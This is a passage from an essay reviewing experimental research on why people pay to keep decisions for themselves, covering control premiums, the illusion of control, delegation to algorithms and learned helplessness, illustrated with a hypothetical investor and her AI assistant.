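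Mistakes about the odds explain little of this. After each block, the subjects estimated how often each image paid, and they put the better free image at 70% to 73%, slightly below the true rate. They tended to underestimate how often the high-paying images paid and overestimate how often the low-paying ones did, so a real gap of 13 percentage points may have seemed closer to 10. In that case, they thought they were paying a premium of 13% or 14% rather than 17%.

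In the third experiment, the same 36 people saw images that all paid 75% of the time, so nothing they did could affect their rewards. When a subject chose the forced option, the computer now picked between two images at random. In some blocks, it also swapped the image a subject had clicked on for the other one. The researchers had assured the subjects in writing that the computer was working properly. Without swaps, subjects chose the free option on 69% of trials. This rate was only 2.4 points lower with swaps on 15% of trials and 5.4 points lower with swaps on 30%, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

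The swaps did change people's later choices. As swaps became more common, subjects who had just taken the forced option were less likely to go back to the free one, but those who had just chosen freely kept doing so. After an ordinary free choice, subjects were more likely to pick the same image again if it had brought a reward. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original pick whether or not the trial had brought a reward. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep control. Repeating the pick might also be a simple way to avoid crediting one image with a reward that came from another.

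These experiments count against several other explanations of why people prefer to choose. Curiosity should fade once people know the odds, but the preference for choosing held steady within blocks or even grew. Someone who wanted variety should have taken the forced option in the third experiment, where the computer mixed the images at random. People also tend to like a thing more after choosing it, but apparently only when the alternatives were close, so this would not explain a preference for choosing between an image that always pays and one that never does. That case also counts against the inflated estimates of Q-learning, because a program's estimates are no longer inflated once it has learned that one image always pays.

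The researchers used learning models to reproduce individual choices, and some of these models added a bonus to any reward that followed a free choice. The bonus corresponds to c in Ruth's calculation. The best model included it for 33 of the 41 subjects in the first experiment who mostly preferred to choose. For 16 of the 58 subjects, the best model also gave weight to the worst image they might pick. Most of these people liked choosing when the images were equally good, but their preference weakened as they stood to lose more from a wrong click, even though they rarely made one.

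The main weakness of these experiments is that the green euro signs were not money. Subjects received 40 euros, ten of which the researchers had described as a bonus for performing every trial correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that large enough payments for each success would abolish the preference in most people, if not all. The 17% they report is a sacrifice of points, and people may give up points more readily than cash.

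### Paying with money

Economists have used real payments to measure the control premium, the money people give up to decide for themselves. Their main worry is overconfidence, of the kind that leads lottery players to favour numbers they have picked. Someone who keeps a decision because she overrates her own skill expects to earn more that way, so she isn't paying for control.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on quiz questions. Each participant chose between winning $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly and winning $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly. To account for overconfidence, before she knew she would be choosing between bets, the researchers had her preview the questions and estimate both people's chances, and paid her in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Based on these estimates, people who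 cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected winnings.

An earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), *The Control Premium*, has somewhat different totals but shows how much people varied. It identifies 69 participants whose choices fitted a consistent price for control. By its stricter measure, 18 of them paid to bet on themselves, 6 paid to bet on their partners, and 45 never gave up expected money to do either. Twenty-six of those 45 faced at least one exact tie, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves in every tie. Almost nobody bet on themselves when they thought their partner's chances were more than 20 percentage points better. So most of these participants either had no c or had one just large enough to break a tie.

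People know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they might also pay to avoid the unknown. Owens and colleagues gave some participants extra information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. When the researchers pooled all the bets, the preference for betting on oneself nearly vanished in the best-informed group, but when they calculated a price for each person, that group had the highest average. Participants had to answer their own quiz questions whichever bets they made, so they were paying to have their earnings depend on their own performance. That is close to control, but some may have paid for the pride of winning on their own answer.

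In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let 50 participants make choices themselves or delegate them. The participants repeatedly picked one of two unfamiliar shapes. In one block they gained £10 for picking the right shape, and in another they lost £10 for picking the wrong one. No rule connected the shapes with the outcomes, so everyone's chance of being right was 50%. After 120 practice trials, participants could hand each choice to an "artificial advisor", a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen.

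The advisor was the better bet on half of the trials, but participants used it on only about 29%. They chose for themselves on nearly half of the trials where delegating would have paid more, and delegated on only 5% of the trials where choosing for themselves would have. When they were playing to win money, choosing for themselves was worth £5 a trial on average, but the advisor had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not. The difference, £3.15, is the control premium. Participants estimated, on average, that they picked the right shape 57% of the time, and correcting for overconfidence using these estimates reduced the premium to £2.50. When participants were trying to avoid losses, the corrected premium was £3.53.

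These are the prices at which the average participant was equally willing to decide or delegate. The average loss was smaller, about 70 pence a trial, because it includes the many trials on which participants made the better-paying choice. Participants earned a fixed payment plus the average result of ten random trials, so the typical participant also lost roughly 70 pence in total.

Participants also estimated how often they had delegated when they should have, and how often they had kept the choice when they should have. Their estimates were accurate on average, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that they knew they were giving up money. But people can know that they get about a quarter of their decisions wrong without knowing which ones. The correction for overconfidence also covers only participants' beliefs about themselves, not their trust in the algorithm. Someone who had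 worked out during practice that the shapes paid at random might well have wondered how an algorithm could be right 90% of the time, and keeping the choice out of distrust would look just like a taste for control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, dealt with overconfidence in another way. Their subjects could keep or give up the right to decide in a task that involved selecting a project, and the experiment separately measured how much they valued the monetary consequences of each arrangement. If someone keeps the right to decide even though she values the money from delegating more, confidence in her own judgement can't be the reason, because she valued the money separately from the question of who decides. The subjects did value the right to decide beyond what it earned them. However, their decisions also affected other people, so some of them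 may have been giving up money for power over others, which Ruth does not want.

All these experiments work out what a decision should be worth to somebody and attribute the rest of what she pays to a desire for control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, warn that any errors in the calculation end up in the remainder too. Their own experiment, with 1,422 online participants, tries to make the decision worth nothing. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same while the top prize in the other changed, until the researchers could tell which prize made the two equally attractive to that person. She could then choose between these two lotteries herself for a price p, or let an anonymous stranger choose for her at no charge. Sometimes p was negative, which meant that she would receive a bonus for choosing. If U is the value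 of either lottery to her and d is the value she places on deciding, her options are worth:

choosing herself: U + d − p

delegating: U

U appears on both sides and cancels out, so she should choose for herself only when d is greater than p. Overconfidence can't affect her choice, because neither lottery is the right answer.

On average d came to 5% of the expected value of the decision, and to 5.6% among people whose choices were highly consistent. Of all participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, at an average of 14%. Another 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, at an average of 9%, and the remaining 19.1% would pay nothing either way. However, the unchanging lottery was worth less than £1.35 on average, so the typical premium was a few pence, and the same people may not be willing to spend thousands of pounds on control.

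The amount people paid was also unrelated to their scores on standard questionnaires, including one that measures how much they want control in general. Either the questionnaires fail to measure the desire seen in the experiment, or paying to pick a lottery has little to do with wanting to run one's own life.

Freundt and colleagues ran another version in which a coin toss replaced the stranger, and the average premium fell by half. This suggests that people were paying partly to make the decision themselves and partly to keep another person out of it. Boehm's idea that humans resent domination might help explain the second motive, although the stranger had only the authority that the participant handed over. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the premium may come from a dislike of leaving things to chance.

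Choosing can also be more fun. Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, had people open boxes that contained points. In one round people picked the boxes themselves, and in another they opened the ones the computer had marked. Both rounds produced the same points. Afterwards, about 83% wanted to choose for themselves in the next round. The more they had enjoyed choosing compared with following the computer, the more likely they were to want this, but how many more points they thought choosing had won them had little or no bearing on it. Opening whichever box the computer has marked is dull, so some of the 83% may have wanted only to be less bored. Such people would gladly give up their decisions for something more interesting to do.

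### When people would rather not decide

More than a quarter of the people in the lottery experiment would pay to avoid a trivial decision, and painful decisions may be much less welcome. A parent who must decide whether doctors should withdraw a dying child's life support may want above all not to be the one who decides. Likewise, in the health care survey that Leotti and colleagues cite, far more people valued having choices than valued making them.

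*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) allows for this in a model where each person has a "delegation preference", which may count for or against handing over a decision. A person who delegates loses control but is also relieved of responsibility for the outcome. In Ruth's calculation, someone who mostly wants that relief has a negative c.

If people delegate to escape regret, they should do it most when things might go badly. The evidence conflicts. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) gave some people a choice in simulated sales and card tasks and gave others none. Having a choice made people more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, also found that the value people place on a decision right depends on whether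 they face gains or losses, as well as on the stakes and the risk. In the shape experiment, by contrast, participants held on to decisions about losses as firmly as decisions about gains. That may be because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't show them the outcomes once delegation became possible, which left them little to regret.

Effort also makes choosing less attractive. Shoval and colleagues found that the preference for choosing shrank substantially when people had to do an unrelated mental task at the same time. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, studied physical effort with a video game. Students charged a weapon by rapidly pressing a key, 11 to 20 times for some weapons and 21 to 30 times for others. Sometimes students could save effort by their choice of weapon. At other times, both weapons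 on offer were from the same category, so the choice gave students no real control over how hard they had to work.

The empty choice motivated students only in a version of the game that also included real choices. This result counts against the view that people always value choosing for its own sake. The students seem to have valued real choices because they saved effort, and to have transferred some of that value to choices that saved none. But Sullivan-Toole and colleagues measured how much students liked the weapons and how well the students performed, and did not test whether they would give anything up to choose.

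Attitudes to choice also vary between cultures, as Iyengar and Lepper's puzzle experiment with children suggests. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) notes that Western cultures in particular tend to equate freedom with individual choice. It adds that every society relies on people giving up some decisions to leaders, employers or families in return for security and other benefits. Neither source measures how much people would give up for control, so we can't tell from them how much this varies between cultures. But the experiments with images, quiz bets and shapes took place in Paris, Delaware and London, and people raised elsewhere might have given up less.

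People who avoid some decisions can still value control for its own sake, just as someone who values her health may still smoke. A parent might want to make her own decisions in general but be unable to bear making this one. The lottery experiment is harder to explain this way, because the 27% who would pay to delegate had almost nothing to gain from it and no painful outcome to avoid. In that setting at least, they either put no positive value on deciding or valued it too little to outweigh their dislike of it.

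### Handing decisions to algorithms

People might object more to delegating to an AI than to a human, or they might object less. The largest premium came from the shape experiment, where the advisors were algorithms. Participants expected to win about £5.67 a trial by choosing for themselves and wanted roughly £2.50 more before they would delegate, a premium of about 44%. The experiments with human delegates found average premiums of 5% to 15%. But the difference may have little to do with machines, because the advisors also charged a fee and participants had reason to doubt their success rates. The image experiments also used a computer, and the premium there was 17%.

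A more direct comparison suggests that many people would rather delegate to a machine than to another person. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants had to make predictions and could get help from an algorithm or from another person. They were told that the two were equally accurate, which was true. When they had to delegate completely, 66% chose the algorithm. When they could adjust the recommendation, another 7% chose it. The option to adjust also made decisions less accurate, so participants gave up some accuracy in return for a say. But because the experiment compared two delegates, it did not measure how much people would have given up to keep the whole decision.

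People may be satisfied with a small say in a decision. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the result. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on trust, reports that being able to make even minimal adjustments made people less averse to an imperfect algorithm. If Ruth is like these people, she could let the assistant invest 95% of her savings and pick investments for the other 5% herself. This would cost her about $4,600 by the time she retires, instead of $92,400. An experiment that offered her only full control or none would greatly overstate what she needs to give up to have a say.

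People may also delegate to machines for reasons unrelated to the machines' skill. In one study for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), participants reported the results of ten die rolls, and most could have a machine do the reporting. Some controlled the machine only by telling it whether to aim for accuracy or profit. A person who wouldn't lie herself might ask for profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. She would then be delegating to avoid control, or at least to avoid feeling that she had it.

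None of these experiments measured what people would give up to keep a decision from a capable AI whose record they believed, as Ruth believes her assistant's. Freundt and colleagues' method could measure this if an AI replaced the stranger. Since a coin toss halved the premium, the premium might be lower for an AI that people regard as a mere device than for one they regard as somebody.

### Terminal value, habit or misfiring rule

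A control premium shows that someone acts as though deciding were worth more to her than the results she expects from it, but it doesn't show why. Ruth may want to pick her own investments and, on reflection, consider $92,400 a fair price for doing so. Control would then be one of her terminal values. But she might also keep the account out of habit, because deciding for herself has worked out well so often that it now feels rewarding whatever the result. The students' liking for empty choices could have arisen this way, and the learning mechanism that Cockburn and colleagues propose would produce something similar. Or she might be following a rule, such as never letting anyone else handle her money, which protects her from most delegates but leads her to the wrong choice with this one.

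In all these cases, Ruth keeps the account as long as the assistant's advantage stays below some amount. We can't distinguish the cases by the size of the premium, which is a formal problem for any AI that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Changes in the premium could reveal more. A habit should weaken when choosing stops bringing benefits. In the image experiments the preference held steady, but each test lasted only about 40 to 50 trials, very few compared with a lifetime of useful choices. If Ruth is following a rule, she should stop once she sees that it was meant for other delegates. In the lottery experiment the stranger could do almost no harm, whichever lottery he picked, and most people still paid to choose. They may have wanted control for its own sake, or they may have applied a rule about strangers without asking whether it mattered here.

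This weakens the argument from redundancy but does not refute it. Its first premise is that control matters to people only because of the good results it brings, yet many people give something up for control that brings them no better results. A defender of the argument can answer that these people are acting from habit or from a heuristic that doesn't fit the situation, and would stop if they saw clearly what they were giving up.

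In the 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues, participants who had their own estimates in front of them bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a group who made no estimates. Seeing the odds may have led some people to give up control they would otherwise have kept, although the difference was little more than chance might produce. Even with the numbers on the screen, some participants knowingly took the worse bet because it was their own. The researchers did not then show them what this had cost and ask whether they would do it again.

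## The illusion of control and what it shows

Some of the people who paid to decide for themselves may have expected better results. According to the argument from illusion, people want control only because they overestimate how much it improves results. Several researchers who measured control premiums corrected for overconfidence, but they used small sums and told people a good deal about the odds. A saver who picks her own funds knows much less about the odds. Whether the argument applies to her depends on how common the illusion is and whether she would still want control without it.

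### Langer's lotteries

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) predicted that people would be overconfident in a game of chance if it had features that normally go with skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In her first study, people bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet almost 50% more against a nervous opponent than against a confident one, though nerves can't affect the draw.

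Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's best-known study in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Fifty-three office workers each paid a dollar for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card that matched one somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked them what price they would sell their card for. People who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

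In another study, Langer varied involvement instead of choice. Some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. She then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The first group was also more confident of winning.

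People who chose their card may have asked a high price for reasons other than a false belief about the odds. They may have liked the player on it, or feared they would regret selling it if it won, as Klusowski and colleagues point out. Clark and Wohl add that people may value a prize more if they feel they brought it about. If so, the choosers could have known that every card had the same chance. The $6.71 gap, the most famous evidence for the illusion of control, would then be something like a control premium, and might be evidence of the desire for control instead.

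### Does choosing create the illusion?

*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (Stefan and David, 2013) combined the results of many later experiments. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. An effect of that size would put the average person in a skill-like situation above about 73% of the comparison group. But the experiments measured very different things, and Stefan and David warn that they may not all concern the same phenomenon. Such an average can also be too high if researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

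Replication problems appeared early. Clark and Wohl report that the gambling researcher Robert Ladouceur and his team struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), drew attention to a 1995 paper by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber that reported four failed attempts to replicate findings by Langer and others.

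Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust when they began their 17 preregistered experiments, which had 10,825 participants. In seven of the experiments, people either picked lottery numbers or colours or received them at random. The choosers felt no more likely to win and bet no more money, whether the odds were easy to work out, hard to work out or unknown. In two more, people who chose from identical-looking chocolates didn't expect to like theirs any better. In one of these, another 152 people could pick a chocolate or take a random one, and 69% preferred the random one. Even the ordinary preference for choosing can disappear when people have nothing to base a choice on.

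The measures might have been too crude to detect an illusion. To check, the researchers gave six lottery numbers different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%, so that choosing really helped. Choosers then bet an average of 25 cents out of 50, and people given numbers at random bet 20. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

Choosers did seem more optimistic in four experiments that asked for a probability. A $1 bonus was in one of several identical boxes. With three boxes, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance of containing the bonus, while people who received one at random said 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise without any effect of choosing. Some people might believe that the middle of three lottery tickets is most likely to win, even though all three have equal chances. Those who can choose take the middle ticket and rate its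 chances highly, while those who get a random ticket usually get a different one and rate its chances lower.

For example, suppose one person in five gives the middle ticket a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else gives each ticket a third. People who choose their own ticket then rate its chances at 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 33.3%, or about 36.7%, on average. People given a random ticket rate theirs at 33.3% on average. This gap is close to the one in the three-box experiment, even though choosing a ticket didn't change anyone's estimate of its chances.

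The last two experiments tested this explanation. Some people estimated each box's chances before they had a box, some after choosing one, and some after receiving one at random. If choosing creates an illusion, the highest chance a person gives any box should go up after a choice. It did not go up, and in the final experiment it averaged 38.0% beforehand, 37.3% after a choice and 40.6% after a random assignment. Before anyone had a box, 33% of people in one experiment and 26% in the other already held the false belief that the boxes had unequal chances, although the instructions said the chances were equal.

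In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one and 20.7% of those who had none yet. The data favoured no effect of choosing over some effect by 50 to 1 when choosers were compared with people who had received a box, and by 22 to 1 when they were compared with people who had none yet. Superstition was a much better predictor of unequal estimates, which were more common among people who believed in things like horoscopes and fate. They were also more common among gamblers with more symptoms of a gambling problem.

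Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues are attacking a straw man. Lottery players pick family birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6, because of beliefs they already hold, and choice lets them act on those beliefs. This is a fair defence of Langer. It also helps the argument from illusion, which doesn't depend on where a false belief comes from. If a player insists on picking her numbers because she thinks she knows the lucky ones, she wants control because of a mistake. But most people in the box experiments had no such belief, and choosing did not give them one.

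Economists, who usually pay people according to their decisions, have also found little sign of the illusion. In *Click‘n’Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) had 331 people collect boxes worth 10 cents each from a set of 100, one of which held a bomb that would destroy their earnings. Dice determined the bomb's position after the collecting ended. Anyone who felt able to influence the outcome should have risked taking more boxes. People who knew they would roll the dice themselves took about 50 boxes on average, compared with about 49 when an experimenter was to roll. A third group, who clicked to collect each box instead of stopping an automatic count, took about 47. In every group, the average estimate of the chance of avoiding the bomb was within two percentage points of the truth.

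Filippin and Crosetto also describe two experiments in which people could ask for control over a lottery. In one, by Charness and Gneezy, 68% wanted to roll the die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of their money. In the other, Li found that fewer than 5% of people thought control would improve their chances, even among those who chose to have it. Nearly everyone who took control therefore did so without the illusion. For them, the second premise of the argument from illusion is false, though Charness and Gneezy's results suggest that the preference for control may often be weak.

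### Lucky streaks and coincidences

Langer also studied causes other than choice. She and Roth reported in 1975 that people who won early in a series of coin tosses thought they were better at predicting the tosses than people who lost early. Eben and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and found the same pattern, but the effect was smaller, at most about half a standard deviation. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a second experiment that also found higher estimates after early wins. However, *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* found that people felt most in control when their success rate rose over time. Luck evidently affects how much control people think they have, but researchers don't agree on which order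 of wins and losses has the most effect.

Frequent success also strengthens the illusion of control. In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) had 78 students try to light a bulb by pressing or not pressing a key, which in fact had no effect. When the students won money each time the bulb lit up, they rated their control at 15 on a scale from 0 to 100 if it lit up on a quarter of trials, and at 43 if it lit up on three quarters.

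These students may have been misled by coincidence rather than by an inflated view of themselves. In a short series of trials, the bulb will sometimes, by chance, light up more often after a press than without one. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people tended to report control when such coincidences occurred. In simulations, sensitivity to coincidences produced the illusion without any further bias. A person who reasons this way is wrong about her control but has some evidence for her belief, and more evidence could correct it.

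### When people have more control than they think

Players have no control over a game of pure chance, so they can only overestimate how much they have. Such games can't show whether people ever underestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied people who had a great deal of control, and found that they underestimated it.

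*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a task in which people judged how much control they had over the colour of a screen by clicking a mouse. When clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, people tended to overestimate their control. When it worked 85% of the time, they underestimated it, and when it always worked, they judged it correctly.

Gino and colleagues conclude that people make imperfect estimates, not that they generally exaggerate. Suppose someone isn't sure what she has observed and mixes it with a guess of 50%, giving the observation a weight of 0.7:

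estimate = 0.7 × true control + 0.3 × 50%

She will estimate 15% when the true figure is 0%, about 26% when it is 15%, and about 75% when it is 85%. An experimenter who tested her only at 0% would conclude that she had an illusion of control. The formula is too simple for a mouse that always works, but in that case she has little uncertainty and hardly needs to guess.

Many Co-Authors is a site where researchers who published with Gino report who handled their data. Moore writes there that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. He has since repeated the second of the paper's three studies and got largely the same results, so the finding doesn't depend on the original data alone.

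If people underestimate their control where they have a lot of it, correcting their mistakes could strengthen the desire for control. Someone who thinks her diet or choice of job makes little difference may let others decide for her, and might want to decide for herself once she learned how much the choice matters. Investing is a more promising case for the debunker. Clark and Wohl mention evidence that stock traders overestimate their skill, and that gamblers do too when they play poker or bet on sports, where skill makes some difference.

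Depressive realism is the theory that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others do. It began with a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students judged how much control a button gave them over a light. The depressed students were fairly accurate, while the others tended to overestimate their control. If the theory were true, a debunker could say that the ordinary wish to run one's own life depends on a flattering mistake that people stop making when they become depressed.

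Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a similar task with 246 online workers and 134 students. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control more, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. Among the students, symptoms made little difference. The researchers had updated some of the 1979 methods, and InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports a debate over whether the study was a direct replication.

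Other researchers had reproduced the 1979 result, but the review *Illusions of causality* suggests that it may arise because depressed people tend to be more passive and so press the button less. Suppose the light comes on in three quarters of 40 rounds, whatever anyone does. A person who presses in 36 rounds sees the light follow 27 of her presses, and has only four rounds without a press for comparison. A person who presses in 20 rounds sees the light 15 times after pressing and 15 times without pressing, so she can easily tell that the button does nothing. Tobias-Webb's experiment fits this explanation, since students who pressed the key more often tended to overestimate their control more. The difference would then have little to do with realism and come from how people test the button, so an active, cheerful person could also judge her control correctly if she sometimes didn't press.

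### Why selection might favour trying in vain

Evolutionary psychologists use an idea called error management to explain why people might overestimate their control. When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, selection can favour creatures that make the less harmful mistake more often. A creature can waste some effort by thinking it has control when it has none, or miss a chance by thinking it has no control when it has some. If missed chances do more harm than wasted effort, selection might favour overestimating control.

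Suppose a thirsty forager comes to a dry riverbed. Digging uses 1 unit of energy, finding water is worth 10 units, and only one riverbed in five has water within reach. If she digs and finds nothing, she loses 1 unit, but if she walks past a riverbed with water, she misses a net gain of 9. Over 100 riverbeds, a forager who always digs uses 100 units and gains 200, so she ends up 100 units ahead of one who never digs. Digging is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding water is above 10%.

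Suppose she digs only when she thinks she will probably succeed. If she correctly puts the chance at 20%, she never digs. If she puts it at 60%, she always digs and does much better, although she fails four times out of five. A forager who could weigh the effort of digging against the expected return wouldn't need the false belief, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than 1. So the example explains a tendency to try, but it explains an illusion only in creatures that decide by a crude rule like hers. As with the camp sites, selection could also have made trying enjoyable and left the belief accurate.

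The economists Gossner and Steiner (2018) reach a related result with a formal model. Their decision-maker can't avoid misjudging some of the facts that matter to her choices, but she has some control over which errors she makes. The errors that harm her least are systematically biased, and an illusion of control is among the biases. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the illusion makes people try for longer. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports that people who had come to feel more control over a light bulb persisted longer with a task as its rewards diminished.

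This explanation gives the debunker an argument about delegation. If the forager doesn't dig, nobody does, whereas if Ruth doesn't pick her investments, her assistant picks them, and probably does it better. A bias toward acting did little harm when the alternative was doing nothing, but it can do a lot of harm when the alternative is a more capable delegate. A saver who keeps control of her account because she overrates her own skill is therefore making the kind of mistake that error management predicts, though Ruth herself isn't making it.

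### A false belief and a mistaken desire

Even if most people exaggerated how much they control, that wouldn't mean they were wrong to want control. Ben, another hypothetical investor, has the same $200,000 as Ruth and the same assistant. He believes he can earn 5.5% a year by picking his own investments, but he would earn 4%, as she would. He expects about $583,600 at retirement if he picks the investments and $530,660 if the assistant does. He would choose to pick them himself even if he cared only about money, so we can't tell from his decision whether he also wants control for its own sake.

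Suppose Ben studies his past results and accepts that he will earn 4%. Keeping the account would now cost him about $92,400. If he keeps it anyway, he has a reason to want control that doesn't depend on his mistake. If he hands it over, the mistake was keeping him in charge, but he may still value control at, say, $50,000. To find out whether any desire remains, someone would have to offer him a delegate who also earned 4%. If he didn't care which of them picked the investments, his desire for control would have come entirely from his false belief, as the argument from illusion requires.

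The experiments with money come close to this test, and some participants judged the odds well and still paid to choose. In the experiment with shapes, overconfidence explained only about a fifth of the premium.

Tobias-Webb and colleagues measured the illusion and the willingness to pay in the same people. Besides the light bulb task, their students played a game in which they won £1 if an ace turned up in one part of a ring of face-down cards and lost £1 if it turned up in another. On some trials, they could pay 10 pence to move the two parts around the ring. The program had fixed the number of wins in advance, so paying could only lose them money. The students paid on 19.4% of these trials, and 50 of the 78 paid at least once.

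Students who overestimated their control over the bulb paid more often, but this accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in how often people paid. Their beliefs about the card game were better predictors, accounting for roughly 20% to 32% of the variation. On average, the students said that moving the parts gave them little extra control, but those who thought it gave them more, or thought the game took more skill, paid more often. This is some of the best evidence for the argument from illusion, though the researchers asked about these beliefs after the game, when students who had paid might have wanted to justify it. People who want control may also convince themselves that it works, in which case correcting the belief would leave the desire in place.

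It can be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Clark and Wohl describe a university statistics course that taught students the mathematics of gambling. The students did better on a test at the end of term, but they gambled as before. A defender of the argument from illusion could say that the students knew the odds during the test but forgot them while gambling. A critic could answer that a mistake about the odds was never the reason they gambled. To settle this, researchers would need to know what the students believed when they placed a bet.

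Someone whose desire really depends on a false belief will give up that desire once she understands the facts, just as the man who reaches for a glass of petrol will put it down when he learns what is in it. A friend might have to grab the glass if there is no time to explain, but Ruth and Ben have twenty years until they retire, which is enough time to explain the facts. If Ben still wants to decide after he has taken in his own record, a debunker needs some reason other than the illusion to discount his desire.

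## Helplessness, stress and the relief that control brings

The argument from relief gives such a reason. Ben may have stopped believing that he invests well, but deciding for himself may still keep him calm. If calm is all he wants, his assistant could pick the investments and just make him feel in control. Most of the evidence is about whether believing they have control calms people even when they don't have it, and much of it goes back to an experiment on dogs.

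### Learned helplessness

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) compared three groups of eight dogs. They strapped each dog in two of the groups into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted, on average, for the first group, so both groups received the same amount of shock. The third group received no shocks at this stage. In later experiments, researchers matched animals in pairs, so that one animal's response ended the shock for both.

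The next day, each dog went into a box with a barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor unless the dog had already jumped to the other side. Over ten trials, the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape 2.6 times on average, and the unshocked dogs failed 2.3 times. The dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed 7.3 times. Six of those eight dogs failed on at least nine trials, and five of the six failed every trial when retested a week later.

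Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. In their view, the dogs had learned in the hammock that nothing they did affected the shocks, so they had little reason to try in the box. The dogs without control had typically stopped pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier did not become helpless after inescapable shocks. They also pressed the useless panel more than dogs without that experience.

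### Control as a difference between two probabilities

The theory needs an exact definition of control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, base theirs on two probabilities, that of an outcome O when the animal performs an act A and that of the same outcome when it doesn't:

control = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Suppose a shock stops within two seconds 90% of the time when a dog presses the panel and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The difference between these probabilities is 0.8. If the shock stops that quickly 90% of the time whether or not the dog presses, the difference is 0, even though relief follows nearly every press. An animal that noticed only what happened after it pressed could not tell these cases apart. An animal also has control when the difference is negative, because it can make the outcome more likely by not pressing. It has no control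 when the difference is zero for everything it can do.

We can apply the definition to the "Approve" button that Ruth's assistant might offer her. Her trades go through with probability 1 whether or not she presses it, so her control is 0. Perceived control is her estimate of the difference between the probabilities with and without pressing. With a placebo control, that estimate is above zero even though the true difference is zero. She could discover this by leaving the button alone once and checking whether the trade went through.

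### Passivity as the default

Passivity is the default response to prolonged stress, and detecting that it has control protects an animal. Seligman and Maier originally assumed the opposite, that a lack of control caused the harm, but brain research has since changed their view. Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which a rat could end shocks to its tail by turning a small wheel, while a paired rat's wheel did nothing. Prolonged shock drives cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, to release serotonin, which makes rats passive and fearful. The signals that excite these cells are equally strong whether or not a rat has control. But when turning the wheel ends the shocks, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex detects the connection and quiets the brainstem cells.

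Two experiments support this account particularly well, because in them actual control was neither sufficient nor necessary to protect rats from later helplessness. In one, researchers switched off the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex while rats had control over the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as efficiently as usual, but later they were as helpless as rats that had lacked control. In the other, researchers used a drug to activate the same region in rats that had no control, and these rats later escaped normally.

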